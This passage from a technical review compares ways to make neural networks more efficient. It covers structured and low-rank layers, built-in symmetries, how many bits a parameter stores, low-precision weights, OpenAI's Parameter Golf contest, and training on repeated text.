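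Some of the image networks may have had more parameters than they needed. In text-to-image generation, an ordinary network with the same 260 million parameters as the looped one scored 84.5% on prompts, less than a point below the ordinary network with 473 million, and used 54% of the larger network's computation. The 3D experiment had no small ordinary network for comparison. Increasing the number of passes from four to eight did help there, raising the accuracy of camera positions from 77.7% to 79.2% with no new parameters and 50% more computation.

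## Do structured matrices and built-in symmetries beat dense layers?

Structured matrices can save both parameters and computation, as the rank-10 layer in the opening section did, whereas looping saves only parameters. The designer fixes the matrix's pattern in advance, and the network multiplies by small matrices without assembling the full one.

### Building a cheaper layer

A dense layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 weights. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2024), in *Compute Better Spent*, give formulas for the size and cost of the usual replacements. With the settings below, four of them need an eighth of the dense layer's multiplications:

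- A low-rank layer reduces the 1,024 inputs to 64 numbers and then expands these to 1,024 outputs.
- A block-diagonal layer splits the inputs into eight groups of 128 and multiplies each group by its own 128 by 128 matrix. Nothing passes from one group to another.
- A Monarch layer uses two block-diagonal steps. It multiplies 16 groups of 64 by their own matrices, deals out the results so that each new group gets four numbers from every old one, and then multiplies the new groups by 16 more matrices. Every output can depend on every input.
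- A tensor-train layer arranges the inputs in a 32 by 32 grid. One 32 by 32 matrix mixes the numbers within each row, and another mixes those within each column. All rows share the first matrix and all columns share the second. At rank 2, the layer adds the results of two such pairs.

| Layer | Trained parameters | Multiplications per use |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Low-rank, rank 64 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
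| Block-diagonal, 8 blocks | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Monarch, 16 blocks | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Tensor-train, rank 2 | 4,096 | 131,072 |

The tensor-train layer has so few parameters because it uses each one 32 times. The others use each parameter once.

The low-rank layer discards most of its input, since only 64 of 1,024 independent directions can affect the output. A Monarch layer can have full rank, so it need not discard anything, but it still can't represent every matrix. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), the version with 32 blocks is restricted because its weights fall into 1,024 squares of 32 by 32, each of rank 1. Qiu and colleagues' own design, the block tensor-train, adds up several Monarch matrices of this kind. With 32 of them it can represent any 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, though it then saves nothing.

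A designer can also use the saved parameters to make the layer wider. With as many parameters as a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, a block-diagonal layer can have about 10,000 neurons if the number of blocks is the square root of the width. The network then carries more information from layer to layer and applies more nonlinear functions to it.

### The exponent or only the constant?

A fair test has to adjust the learning rate to the structure. The Adam optimiser changes every weight by roughly the same amount each step. In a dense layer with 1,024 inputs, the changes to 1,024 weights add up in every output, so a wide layer needs a low learning rate. In the Monarch layer above, each sum has only 64 terms. Qiu and colleagues therefore multiply the dense layer's learning rate by 16, then halve it because two sets of matrices change at once. When they kept the dense layer's rate, most structured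 networks soon stopped improving with size, and the benefit of the structure did not appear.

With adjusted learning rates, they trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured how training error fell with computation. Error fell with a larger exponent than in dense networks when the layers were block tensor-trains, so the advantage of block tensor-train layers grew with scale. Monarch layers with four blocks matched or beat dense layers but did not improve the exponent. Tensor-train layers scaled worse than dense ones. On ImageNet, a Vision Transformer with block tensor-train layers matched a standard one with up to 3.8 times less computation.

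These results come from networks trained for hundreds of passes over small image collections, and error on new images did not follow a clean power law. In a small language model, the block tensor-train again reached the same loss with less computation, but nearly all of the gain came from the output layer, which calculates a probability for each possible token. That layer accounts for a smaller share of the computation in larger models, so the gain would probably shrink.

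Much of the same team then compared the lowest loss each structure could reach for a given amount of training compute, with enough data that the models did not have to repeat any. In *Searching for Efficient Linear Layers over a Continuous Space of Structured Matrices*, Potapczynski, Qiu and colleagues (2024) described two-factor structures by seven adjustable numbers. Low-rank, Monarch and tensor-train matrices each correspond to one setting of these numbers, and most other settings gave structures that had no name. The language models had 120,000 to 76 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 96 characters, which kept the output layer from distorting the results.

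Parameter sharing (using each parameter in several multiplications) and low rank explained most of the differences. Structures with either property scaled worse than dense layers. Structures with full rank and no sharing, including Monarch and block tensor-train, were almost indistinguishable from dense layers, however sparse they were. Structure can therefore change the scaling exponent, but on text the changes made scaling worse. Results were similar for predicting image pixels and imitating a random network, although many structures beat dense layers on pixels at small sizes.

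The result for sharing counts against most of the compressed encodings discussed so far, because frequency codes, generator networks and loops all use each trained parameter in many multiplications. Potapczynski and colleagues instead gave the network more parameters than it uses for any one token, by turning every layer into a mixture of 16 structured experts with two active at a time. This model needed 5.3 times less training compute than a dense model to reach the same loss, while a standard mixture of experts needed 4.1 times less.

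### Larger language models

Other experiments used models with hundreds of millions of parameters or more. *Building on Efficient Foundations* (Wei, Moalla and colleagues, 2024) replaced the feedforward layers, which process each token separately and hold over 60% of a Transformer's parameters. *Monarch-Muon* (Miasnikov, Kabirov and colleagues, 2026) trained Monarch layers with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each matrix as a whole instead of number by number.

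Within each study, the structured and full-size models in the table trained on the same amount of text. Neither study includes an ordinary model with as few parameters as the structured one. The last column shows how much loss such a model would add, as estimated from the C4 scaling law given earlier.

| Structure | Parameters, full-size → structured | Loss added | Loss added by an ordinary model of the reduced size (estimate) |
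|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank feedforward layers | 1,274 → 985 million | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Low-rank feedforward layers | 1,274 → 744 million | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Monarch, 2 blocks | 257 → 224 million | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Monarch, 4 blocks | 257 → 164 million | 0.15 | 0.10 |

By this estimate, low-rank layers are about as good as making the model smaller, and Monarch layers are worse. The constants come from different text, so small differences mean little, but the estimate gives no evidence that the structure makes better use of each parameter.

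Monarch layers did better in a mixture of experts. The Monarch version, with 767 million parameters, had a loss of 2.68, compared with 2.65 for the ordinary model with 1.03 billion. Miasnikov and colleagues point out that 2.68 matches an ordinary model trained with AdamW, but that comparison changes both the structure and the optimiser. At the scale of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a training step with Monarch layers took 45% less time than with dense layers and Muon, but only 5% less than with dense layers and AdamW. They did not train a model of that size to test its quality.

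**Difficulties in training.** Part of the penalty may come from training rather than the structure. If a layer's matrix is the product UV, doubling U and halving V leaves it unchanged, so nothing keeps the two factors in proportion. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, found that this imbalance made changes to the full matrix 10 to 30 times larger than in ordinary training. Their method limits each change according to the current size of both factors. For a model with 454 million parameters, it reduced perplexity from 14.57 to 12.11, which lowered the loss by 0.185 nats, more than any of the penalties in the table.

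With this method, the 454-million-parameter model, whose matrices were all low-rank except the embeddings, matched an ordinary 780-million-parameter model trained with the same compute. But at equal compute, the smaller model can train on about 1.7 times as much text, and so could an ordinary model of its size. The C4 scaling law predicts that this ordinary model would be only 0.014 nats worse than the larger one, so low rank may account for very little of the saving. Janson and colleagues show low-rank models beating ordinary ones of similar size, but the ordinary ones were trained with less compute.

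Wei and colleagues report a similar result at equal compute. A model with 464 million parameters, low-rank feedforward layers and slimmer attention had a perplexity of 14.27, compared with 14.29 for an ordinary model with 729 million. It also generated text 17% faster than an ordinary model with equally slim attention.

Janson and colleagues estimate that low-rank models could halve the cost of running a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs. They derive this from a difference of 0.011 between the fitted exponents of two scaling laws, which they assume have the same constant. Their largest runs in this analysis used about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly three million.

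Models with similar loss can also differ internally. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared five low-rank training methods with ordinary training at up to 350 million parameters. Even when perplexity was close, the low-rank models reached different solutions, and their internal states diverged from the ordinary model's, increasingly so in later layers.

The most encouraging large-scale result again involves experts. *LatentMoE* (2026) compresses each token's internal state fourfold before passing it to the experts, so each expert needs less computation. In a model with 95 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, one version used the freed computation to add expert capacity. It was more accurate than the standard design on every test, with the same number of parameters. Another version roughly matched the standard design's accuracy with much less computation.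 As in Potapczynski and colleagues' mixture, the structure helped by making room for more distinct parameters, not by reducing the need for them.

### Convolution and other symmetries

Unlike low-rank and Monarch matrices, convolution relies on an assumption about what the inputs represent. Suppose the 1,024 inputs are the pixels of a 32 by 32 image and the outputs form a grid of the same size. With a 3 by 3 filter, each output depends only on the nine pixels around its position, which reduces the dense layer's million weights to about 9,000. The layer then uses the same nine weights at every position, so it has only nine parameters. Limiting each output to nearby pixels reduces both parameters and computation, but sharing the weights reduces only parameters, because the layer still performs about 9,000 multiplications.

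A practical layer has many filters. With 64 input and 64 output numbers per pixel, it has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 parameters, whereas a dense layer with the same inputs and outputs would have 4.3 billion.

Using the same weights everywhere makes sense because an edge looks the same in any part of an image. If the image shifts, the layer's output shifts with it. This property is called equivariance. In general, a network f is equivariant to a transformation g if

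f(g · x) = g · f(x)

so transforming the input and then running the network gives the same result as running it first and transforming the output. For a rotated molecule, the forces on the atoms should rotate in the same way, while its energy should stay the same. An equivariant network satisfies this before any training. An ordinary one has to learn it, and researchers often help by adding randomly rotated copies of the examples, which is known as data augmentation.

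Transformers also have this kind of built-in regularity, because they apply the same weights to every token. Even the dense layers in the language experiments shared weights across positions, so those experiments tested whether more structure would help, not whether a network can do without any.

### Colliding objects

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested symmetry on a physics problem where it holds exactly. Three to ten solid objects fall and collide in a simulation, and the network predicts their next positions from the previous two. One network was a standard Transformer, and the other was as similar as possible but equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. Both moved each object as a rigid whole, because predicting its corners separately had worked much worse.

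With nearly unlimited data, the equivariant network had about half the standard Transformer's loss at every compute budget from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs. By the fitted law, the standard Transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. The exponents were 0.236 for the equivariant network and 0.268 for the standard one, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, so the symmetry changed the constant but did not clearly change the exponent. Extrapolated, the two curves would meet at around 10^27 FLOPs, but the fits are too uncertain to tell whether they would meet at all.

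The equivariant network also needed far fewer parameters. At 10^18 FLOPs, the fitted laws give a best size of about 90,000 parameters for it and about a million for the standard network. It shares parameters heavily, so it does roughly ten times as much computation per parameter. Sharing parameters made language models worse, but here it gives better results than the standard network at the same compute.

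However, FLOP counts make the equivariant network look faster to train than it was, because its many small operations ran inefficiently. Two models with the same FLOP count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time.

Brehmer and colleagues fixed training at 10^18 FLOPs and varied the number of distinct examples. With fewer examples, the standard Transformer fell further behind the equivariant network. With data augmentation, it caught up completely after thousands of passes over a small dataset. Augmentation made no difference in a single pass over a large dataset, where the equivariant network kept its lead. Augmentation can therefore make up for missing data, but in these tests it did not remove the equivariant network's advantage in compute.

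### Forces between atoms

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports a stronger effect. Its networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, and were trained on up to 34 million molecules. The last column, calculated from each design's exponent, shows how much more training compute that design needs to halve its loss.

| Network | How it handles rotation | Compute exponent | Compute to halve the loss |
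|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learns it from data | 0.142 | 132× |
| EGNN | Uses vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55× |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 15× |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 6× |

The designs also differed in how much data they needed, though by a smaller factor. When data limited performance, halving the loss took about nine times as many molecules for the unconstrained network but only 2.5 times as many for eSEN. If these trends continue, an unconstrained network would fall further behind with every increase in scale, the opposite of what one would expect from the bitter lesson.

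Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried other ways to give the unconstrained network the symmetry. When they trained it on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, it eventually overfitted without augmentation, and with augmentation it only returned to its original exponent of about 0.14. Penalising it for inconsistent answers on five rotated copies took six times as much compute and left the exponent unchanged.

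The four networks differ in more than symmetry, though. GemNet-OC combines information from four atoms at a time, which may be why it scales better than EGNN. Comparing versions of eSEN is cleaner, and there too, more detailed rotating quantities improved the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train a standard Transformer stably on this task, so their unconstrained network may be a weaker baseline than Brehmer and colleagues' was. This could partly explain why Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a better exponent and Brehmer and colleagues found only a better constant.

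The size of the effect is also hard to explain. On Sharma and Kaplan's account, symmetry should improve the exponent by reducing the number of dimensions the network has to learn. But the molecules had about 27 atoms on average, or 81 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry may do more than reduce the dimension of the data.

### When structure becomes a limit

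Some successful models do without these symmetries. Brehmer and colleagues report that the developers of two such models found no benefit in equivariant designs and used augmentation instead. One is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and the other generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. Such decisions reflect speed and ease of engineering as well as accuracy, and they are not scaling studies. But they show that the advantage measured in FLOPs doesn't always carry over to a finished system.

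The Vision Transformer drops most of convolution's assumptions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) reported that the model did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but better after pretraining on about 300 million images. The model still keeps a coarse form of convolution's weight sharing, because it cuts each image into small squares and applies the same weights to all of them.

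A common explanation is that structure helps when it matches the data and limits accuracy when it doesn't. A correct assumption rules out only wrong functions, so the network needs fewer examples to learn the right one. But a network built on a false assumption can't represent the right function, no matter how much data it trains on.

The laws of physics are the same in every direction, and building this symmetry into a model helped at every scale that Brehmer and colleagues or Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested. Convolution is based on the assumptions that position doesn't matter and that only nearby pixels are related. These are only roughly true of photographs, since the sky is usually at the top and distant parts of an image can be related. For photographs, building in these assumptions helped most when data was scarce.

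"Ceiling" is too strong a word for the effect of choosing the wrong structure. In Potapczynski and colleagues' experiments, loss kept falling as a power law for every structure, including those that scaled badly. A low-rank layer of fixed width does have a limit, but a designer can widen the layer. The wrong structures had smaller exponents, so the extra compute needed to match a dense network grew with scale but remained finite.

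Language has no known symmetry as exact as rotation in physics. Potapczynski and colleagues partly tested whether an automatic search could still find a useful regularity in it. They found many structures that were as good as dense layers for text, but none that were clearly better. However, they searched only fixed patterns within a layer, and a regularity of language might depend on what the words mean, which no fixed pattern can adjust to.

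## How much can a parameter store, and what wins when file size is fixed?

Most comparisons so far have counted trained parameters, but a model's file size also depends on how many bits each parameter takes up, usually 16. A developer can shrink the file by using fewer parameters or by storing each one in fewer bits. How far the second approach can go depends on how much information training puts into each parameter.

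### Measuring storage in bits

Ordinary text is a poor test of how much a model stores, because the model can predict much of a sentence from the rules of the language without storing anything about that sentence. Researchers therefore train models on invented data whose information content is known.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures how many bits a model stores per parameter by training it on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. Each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. There are 200 possible cities, so a model that has learned nothing about a person's birth city gives the right one a probability of 1/200, or 7.6 bits of uncertainty. If training raises the probability to 1/2, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the model has stored 6.6 bits. The six attributes contain 47.6 bits per person, and the name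 adds a few more. The total number of stored bits for all people is then divided by the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter regardless of depth and width, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text described people who almost never appeared twice, the amount stored about the other people, who each appeared 100 times, fell 20-fold. Marking those people's biographies with a special token reduced the loss to twofold.

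Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. Each string has 64 tokens, each equally likely to be any of 2,048 options, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, the total a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The two figures differ partly because the experiments count different things. The biography score counts only names and attributes, although the model also has to store how English sentences express them. Random strings have no grammar to learn, so every stored bit counts. Training time also affects the result. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test on a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. *How Large Must a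 Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter when models memorised random labels. A reasonable range is 2 to 4 bits per parameter for a language model that has trained for a long time on the data it has to store, though there is no universal constant.

All these figures are far below the 16 bits that a parameter occupies. When Morris and colleagues trained their models with 32-bit numbers instead, the average rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Ordinary training therefore makes almost no use of the extra digits that Boué's formula and Zhang's construction rely on.

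The figures also show that a language model can memorise only a small part of its training text. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, with 1.87 nats of unpredictability per token, the text contains about 54 unpredictable bits per parameter, which is 15 times what Morris and colleagues found a parameter can hold.

### Do some designs store more per parameter?

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) points out that, by the counting argument, if each parameter holds a constant number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the information in the facts. A recent experiment seems to contradict this. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report that storage capacity grows exponentially with a Transformer's width.

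Researchers trained one-layer models to recall random facts and searched for the smallest width at which a model could reproduce every fact. Each fact linked two entities, from a set of up to 16,640, through one of three relations. For the largest set, which had 49,920 facts, a width of about 19 was enough. A layer of that width has only 4,617 parameters, which hold less than 150,000 bits even at 32 bits each, but the facts contain about 700,000 bits.

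The remaining information is in the embedding table, which has a separate row of trained numbers for every entity and makes up 99% of the model. With all parameters included, the six largest sets of facts gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. The exponential growth describes only the small part of the model outside the table.

Basareh and colleagues also tested facts that follow a rule. In one dataset every relation was symmetric, as with siblings, so half the facts implied the other half. A narrower model could store these facts than random ones, but only after an extensive search for good training settings. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, both kinds of facts needed the same width. With standard training, a model can therefore fail to use a regularity that it is able to use.

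A shorter code does not store more bits per parameter either. Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA adapters, which are low-rank corrections to a frozen model. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, less than the 3.95 bits measured when training every weight. Even on a frozen random network, which contains no knowledge, an adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter once the researchers added a single trained number to rescale the outputs. Looping did not increase the bits stored per parameter in Ouro's tests either.

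Mixture-of-experts models save computation but not storage space. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a model with 32 experts per layer used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge per parameter.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked released models 1,400 factual questions, many about obscure matters such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token.

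Li estimates that the factual knowledge of models of a given size improved by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had followed the density trend that Xiao and colleagues measured on benchmarks, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month. This supports the suspicion that newer small models have improved mostly in skills and not in how much they store. However, Li removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the relationship between size and knowledge look cleaner than it is.

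### A worked example

Suppose a model has to store Allen-Zhu and Li's six attributes for ten million people. The attributes take 47.6 bits per person. There are 160 million possible names, so specifying which ten million occur adds about log₂ 16 = 4 bits per person. The total is 516 million bits.

By the counting bound, the model needs at least 32 million parameters at 16 bits each. In practice, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model learns nearly everything if it has one parameter for every 1.8 bits of facts, which gives 287 million parameters, nine times the minimum. If each fact appears only 100 times in training, the model needs at least 516 million.

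Training also takes a lot of compute. Allen-Zhu and Li needed 8.5 days on 64 A100 chips to train a model with roughly 255 million parameters on ten million biographies, with each fact appearing 1,000 times.

### Fewer bits per weight

Since training uses only a few of the 16 bits, removing some of the others should do little harm. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision. A program typically takes a group of, say, 64 weights, records one scale for the group, and rounds each weight to one of a few multiples of that scale. Eight bits allow 256 levels, and four bits allow 16. A ternary weight can only be −1, 0 or +1 times the scale, so it needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) reports that the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model take 8 GB at 32 bits each. They would take 1 GB at 4 bits and about 0.4 GB as ternary weights, plus space for the scales.

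The simplest way to shrink a model is to round its weights after training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on stored facts, while rounding to 4 bits cut them from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. The network can also run with rounded weights throughout training, while the program applies corrections to a more precise copy. The program discards that copy when training ends, so this method saves storage but not training memory.

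Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, used the biography test to measure what models retain when trained at low precision. The table shows their results for models with 27 million parameters. The standard schedule lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, and the other lowers it only in the last tenth. The last column uses the better result in each row to show the stored facts relative to the size of the weights in the file. That size counts the embedding and output layers at 4 bits in every row but the first, as in the experiment, and excludes the scales.

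| Precision of most weights | Bits of facts per parameter, standard schedule | Late decay | Bits of facts per 100 bits of file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.72 | 1.64 | 11 |
| 8 bits | 1.59 | 1.68 | 22 |
| 4 bits | 1.00 | 1.23 | 31 |
| 3 bits | 0.55 | 0.90 | 29 |
| Ternary | 0.16 | 0.41 | 22 |

A model trained at 4 bits stores the most facts for a given file size, although each parameter holds less than at 8 or 16 bits. At 4 bits, storing the facts about the ten million people would take about 420 million parameters instead of 287 million, but the file would shrink from 287 MB at 8 bits to 210 MB. When file size is fixed, the better model can therefore be the one with more parameters.

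Rounding after training worked much worse. None of the four methods that Paudel and Sheshappanavar tried kept more than 0.17 bits per parameter at 4 bits, and none kept a measurable amount at 3 bits or ternary precision. These models were nearly at capacity because their training data contained more facts than they could store. Other researchers have made usable 3-bit language models by rounding after training, so the failure applies to precise facts and not to everything a model can do.

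Under the standard learning-rate schedule, the measured capacity of larger ternary models first rose and then fell sharply. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the fall to the birth month, which these models never learned to predict. The output weights for the twelve months kept growing, and the models began to give confident wrong answers, which lower measured capacity. Predictions of the city, the year and other attributes barely changed. Most of the apparent loss is therefore a penalty for bad guesses about one attribute, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar do not establish how much knowledge the models actually lost. Lowering the learning rate only at the end of training prevented the fall. Ternary models then stored about a quarter as much as 16-bit ones at all three sizes tested, up to 47 million parameters.

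A scaling law for precision that Kumar and colleagues published in 2024 also predicts a value close to a quarter. As Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe it, the law treats a low-precision model as an ordinary one with a smaller effective parameter count, much as Schwethelm and colleagues treat looped models. This prediction is an extrapolation, because Kumar and colleagues trained models only at 3 to 16 bits, and it depends on an extra term in their formula.

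With the C4 constants used earlier, reducing a Chinchilla-sized model's effective parameter count to a quarter would raise its loss by only 0.05 nats. Developers who judge low-bit models by loss alone may therefore miss a large drop in the number of facts those models can store.

If a ternary model does behave like an 8-bit model with a quarter as many weights, its file is only about a fifth smaller. The ternary model uses 1.58 bits per weight, while the 8-bit model uses 8 bits for every four ternary weights, or 2 bits per ternary weight. The ternary model also has four times as many weights to apply, although multiplying by −1, 0 or +1 takes little computation on suitable hardware.

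### Keeping facts in a table

A developer can also store facts outside the trained network. With retrieval, the model looks up relevant text when it needs it. With a lookup table, a program finds an entry by its key and passes the value to the model. Both methods change how densely the system stores the facts, but not how much information the facts contain.

A simple table of the ten million people would store a 28-bit name code and 48 bits of attributes for each person. That comes to 95 MB, about a third the size of the 8-bit model and less than half the size of the 4-bit one. Adding a person takes one new row instead of hundreds of training examples. The system still needs a network to turn a question into a lookup and use the answer. The table also helps only with facts that fit its format.

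If the system retrieves ordinary text instead, the saving disappears. Allen-Zhu and Li's example biography has about 330 characters, so ten million biographies of that length would take about 3.3 GB before compression, over ten times as much as the 8-bit model. Retrieval from text reduces the number of trained parameters, but it moves the facts to a larger file, which a fair comparison has to include.

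### Parameter Golf

In March and April 2026, OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, an open contest to produce the best language model that fit within 16 MB. The limit included both the weights and the training code, and the rules allowed ten minutes of training on eight H100 chips. The score was the loss in bits per byte on unseen web text.

OpenAI's starting model, a nine-layer Transformer with 8-bit weights, scored 1.2244. Within six weeks, the best verified score had fallen to 1.058. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the company reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard, and some of the strongest results came from careful tuning of existing components.

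Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed 1,430 scored entries to find out which techniques helped. They searched the entries' descriptions for 84 techniques. For each technique, they subtracted the average score of the entries that used it from the average of those that did not. Lower scores are better, so a positive difference means the entries with the technique did better. They repeated the comparison among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10.

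| Technique | Entries | Difference, all entries | Difference, strong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram table with backoff | 28 | +0.180 | +0.080 |
| Rounding with GPTQ | 664 | +0.155 | slightly negative |
| 6-bit weights | 968 | +0.130 | hard to isolate |
| Running some layers repeatedly | 405 | +0.079 | slightly negative |
| Ternary weights | 188 | −0.013 | – |
| Universal Transformer | 38 | −0.098 | – |
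| Only 8-bit weights | 258 | −0.200 | – |

Moving from 8 to 6 bits helped because it freed roughly 4 MB, which participants used for two more layers and wider feedforward layers. As in the biography example, they gave up precision per weight to fit more weights in the file. The analysis has no separate category for 4-bit weights, so it doesn't show that 6 bits is better than 4.

About 80 million ternary weights could fit into 16 MB, compared with 21 million weights at 6 bits, but the entries that used ternary weights did slightly worse than average. This agrees with the biography test, where ternary weights stored fewer facts per bit of file than 4-bit weights.

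**Sharing layers.** Universal Transformers, which repeat one layer for their entire depth, did clearly worse than average. Repeating a few selected layers was much more popular and became one of the twelve most common techniques among the strong entries, but it gave no measurable advantage there.

The analysis is observational, so these differences can't show how much each technique helped. Nobody assigned techniques at random, and participants copied one another's best programs. Techniques that appeared late look better than they are because they were usually in entries that already contained most earlier improvements. The 8-bit weights did poorly for the opposite reason, as many of the entries using them date from the first days of the contest. Comparing only strong entries removes much of this bias, and most of the apparent gains disappear. Nearly all strong entries used certain techniques,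 such as 6-bit weights, which leaves too few comparable entries without them to measure an effect.

A change in evaluation also accounts for about a fifth of the fall from 1.2244 to 1.058. The original evaluation cut the text into separate blocks, so the model had little context at the start of each one. Overlapping the blocks lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the weights.

An n-gram table records how often each character or byte has followed each short sequence. When a sequence is missing from the table, the program backs off to a shorter one. Contest entries that used a table averaged its probabilities with those of the neural network. Among the strong entries, those with a table scored 0.080 lower on average. The 95% interval for this reduction, 0.06 to 0.10, lies entirely above the interval for every other technique. This suggests that a small network should not use its parameters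 for short patterns that a table can store in less space.

The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests. Only about 5% of the strong entries used the method. All strong entries scored below 1.10, so an advantage of 0.080 puts this group's average below 1.02, which is better than the best verified score of 1.058. Much of the advantage must therefore come from scores that OpenAI did not verify. In the final phase, when n-gram methods spread, the verified record improved by only about 0.006. Some entries also built their tables from text they had just read during the evaluation. Those tables adapt the model to the test text, and their contents take up no space in the submitted file.

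The contest's ten-minute training limit puts some encodings at a disadvantage. A looped model trains on less text because its extra passes take time. Ten minutes would cover only a small fraction of the 500 training rounds that Shuvaev and colleagues used for their g-networks. None of the 84 techniques in the analysis is a hypernetwork, a frequency code or a random subspace. The contest is good evidence about what works when both storage and training time are scarce, but a developer with days to train a 16 MB model might choose a different encoding.

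## Can better use of data replace more data?

Parameter Golf limited file size and training time. For the largest models, text is also becoming scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with twice the parameters should train on twice the text. A developer who runs out of text can train on the same text again, select it more carefully, or have a model write more.

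### Reading the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues used about 400 training runs to measure what repetition is worth. They replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

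| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U | 1 × U |
| 4 | 4 × U | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 16 × U | 10.5 × U |
| 64 | 64 × U | 15.8 × U |

Four passes over the same text are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

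According to this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that makes too many passes overfits, and its loss on new text rises. For example, the formula badly underestimated the loss of models that made 44 passes.

The safe number of passes also isn't fixed. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters and compared repeated text with new text directly. In a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. With more passes, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about five passes for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for those trained on 300. Compared with training on the same amount of new text, repetition raised the loss by roughly

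0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (passes − 1)·N/U

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters trains on 2 billion tokens in total. With four passes over 500 million distinct tokens, z is 0.6 and the loss rises by 0.012. With 16 passes over 125 million distinct tokens, z is 12 and the loss rises by 0.29.

Since z grows with N, the best number of passes over the same text falls as models get larger, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. For a collection of 500 million tokens, the fitted formulas give a best size of 164 million parameters and about five passes, and more compute makes the result worse. This suggests that a developer with little text should train a small model. However, Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe for every model, and other researchers have found that a different recipe reverses the conclusion.

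The order of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times before moving to the next, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, although the model saw every token equally often.

### More parameters can replace some data

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With standard training, too many passes or too many parameters led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

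The remedy was much stronger weight decay. At each training step, weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero, so a weight stays large only if the training text keeps supporting it. This makes it harder for the model to memorise accidents of the text. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best values were 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2 for 1.4 billion. With the right setting for each size, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

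L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The constant is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained on this text.

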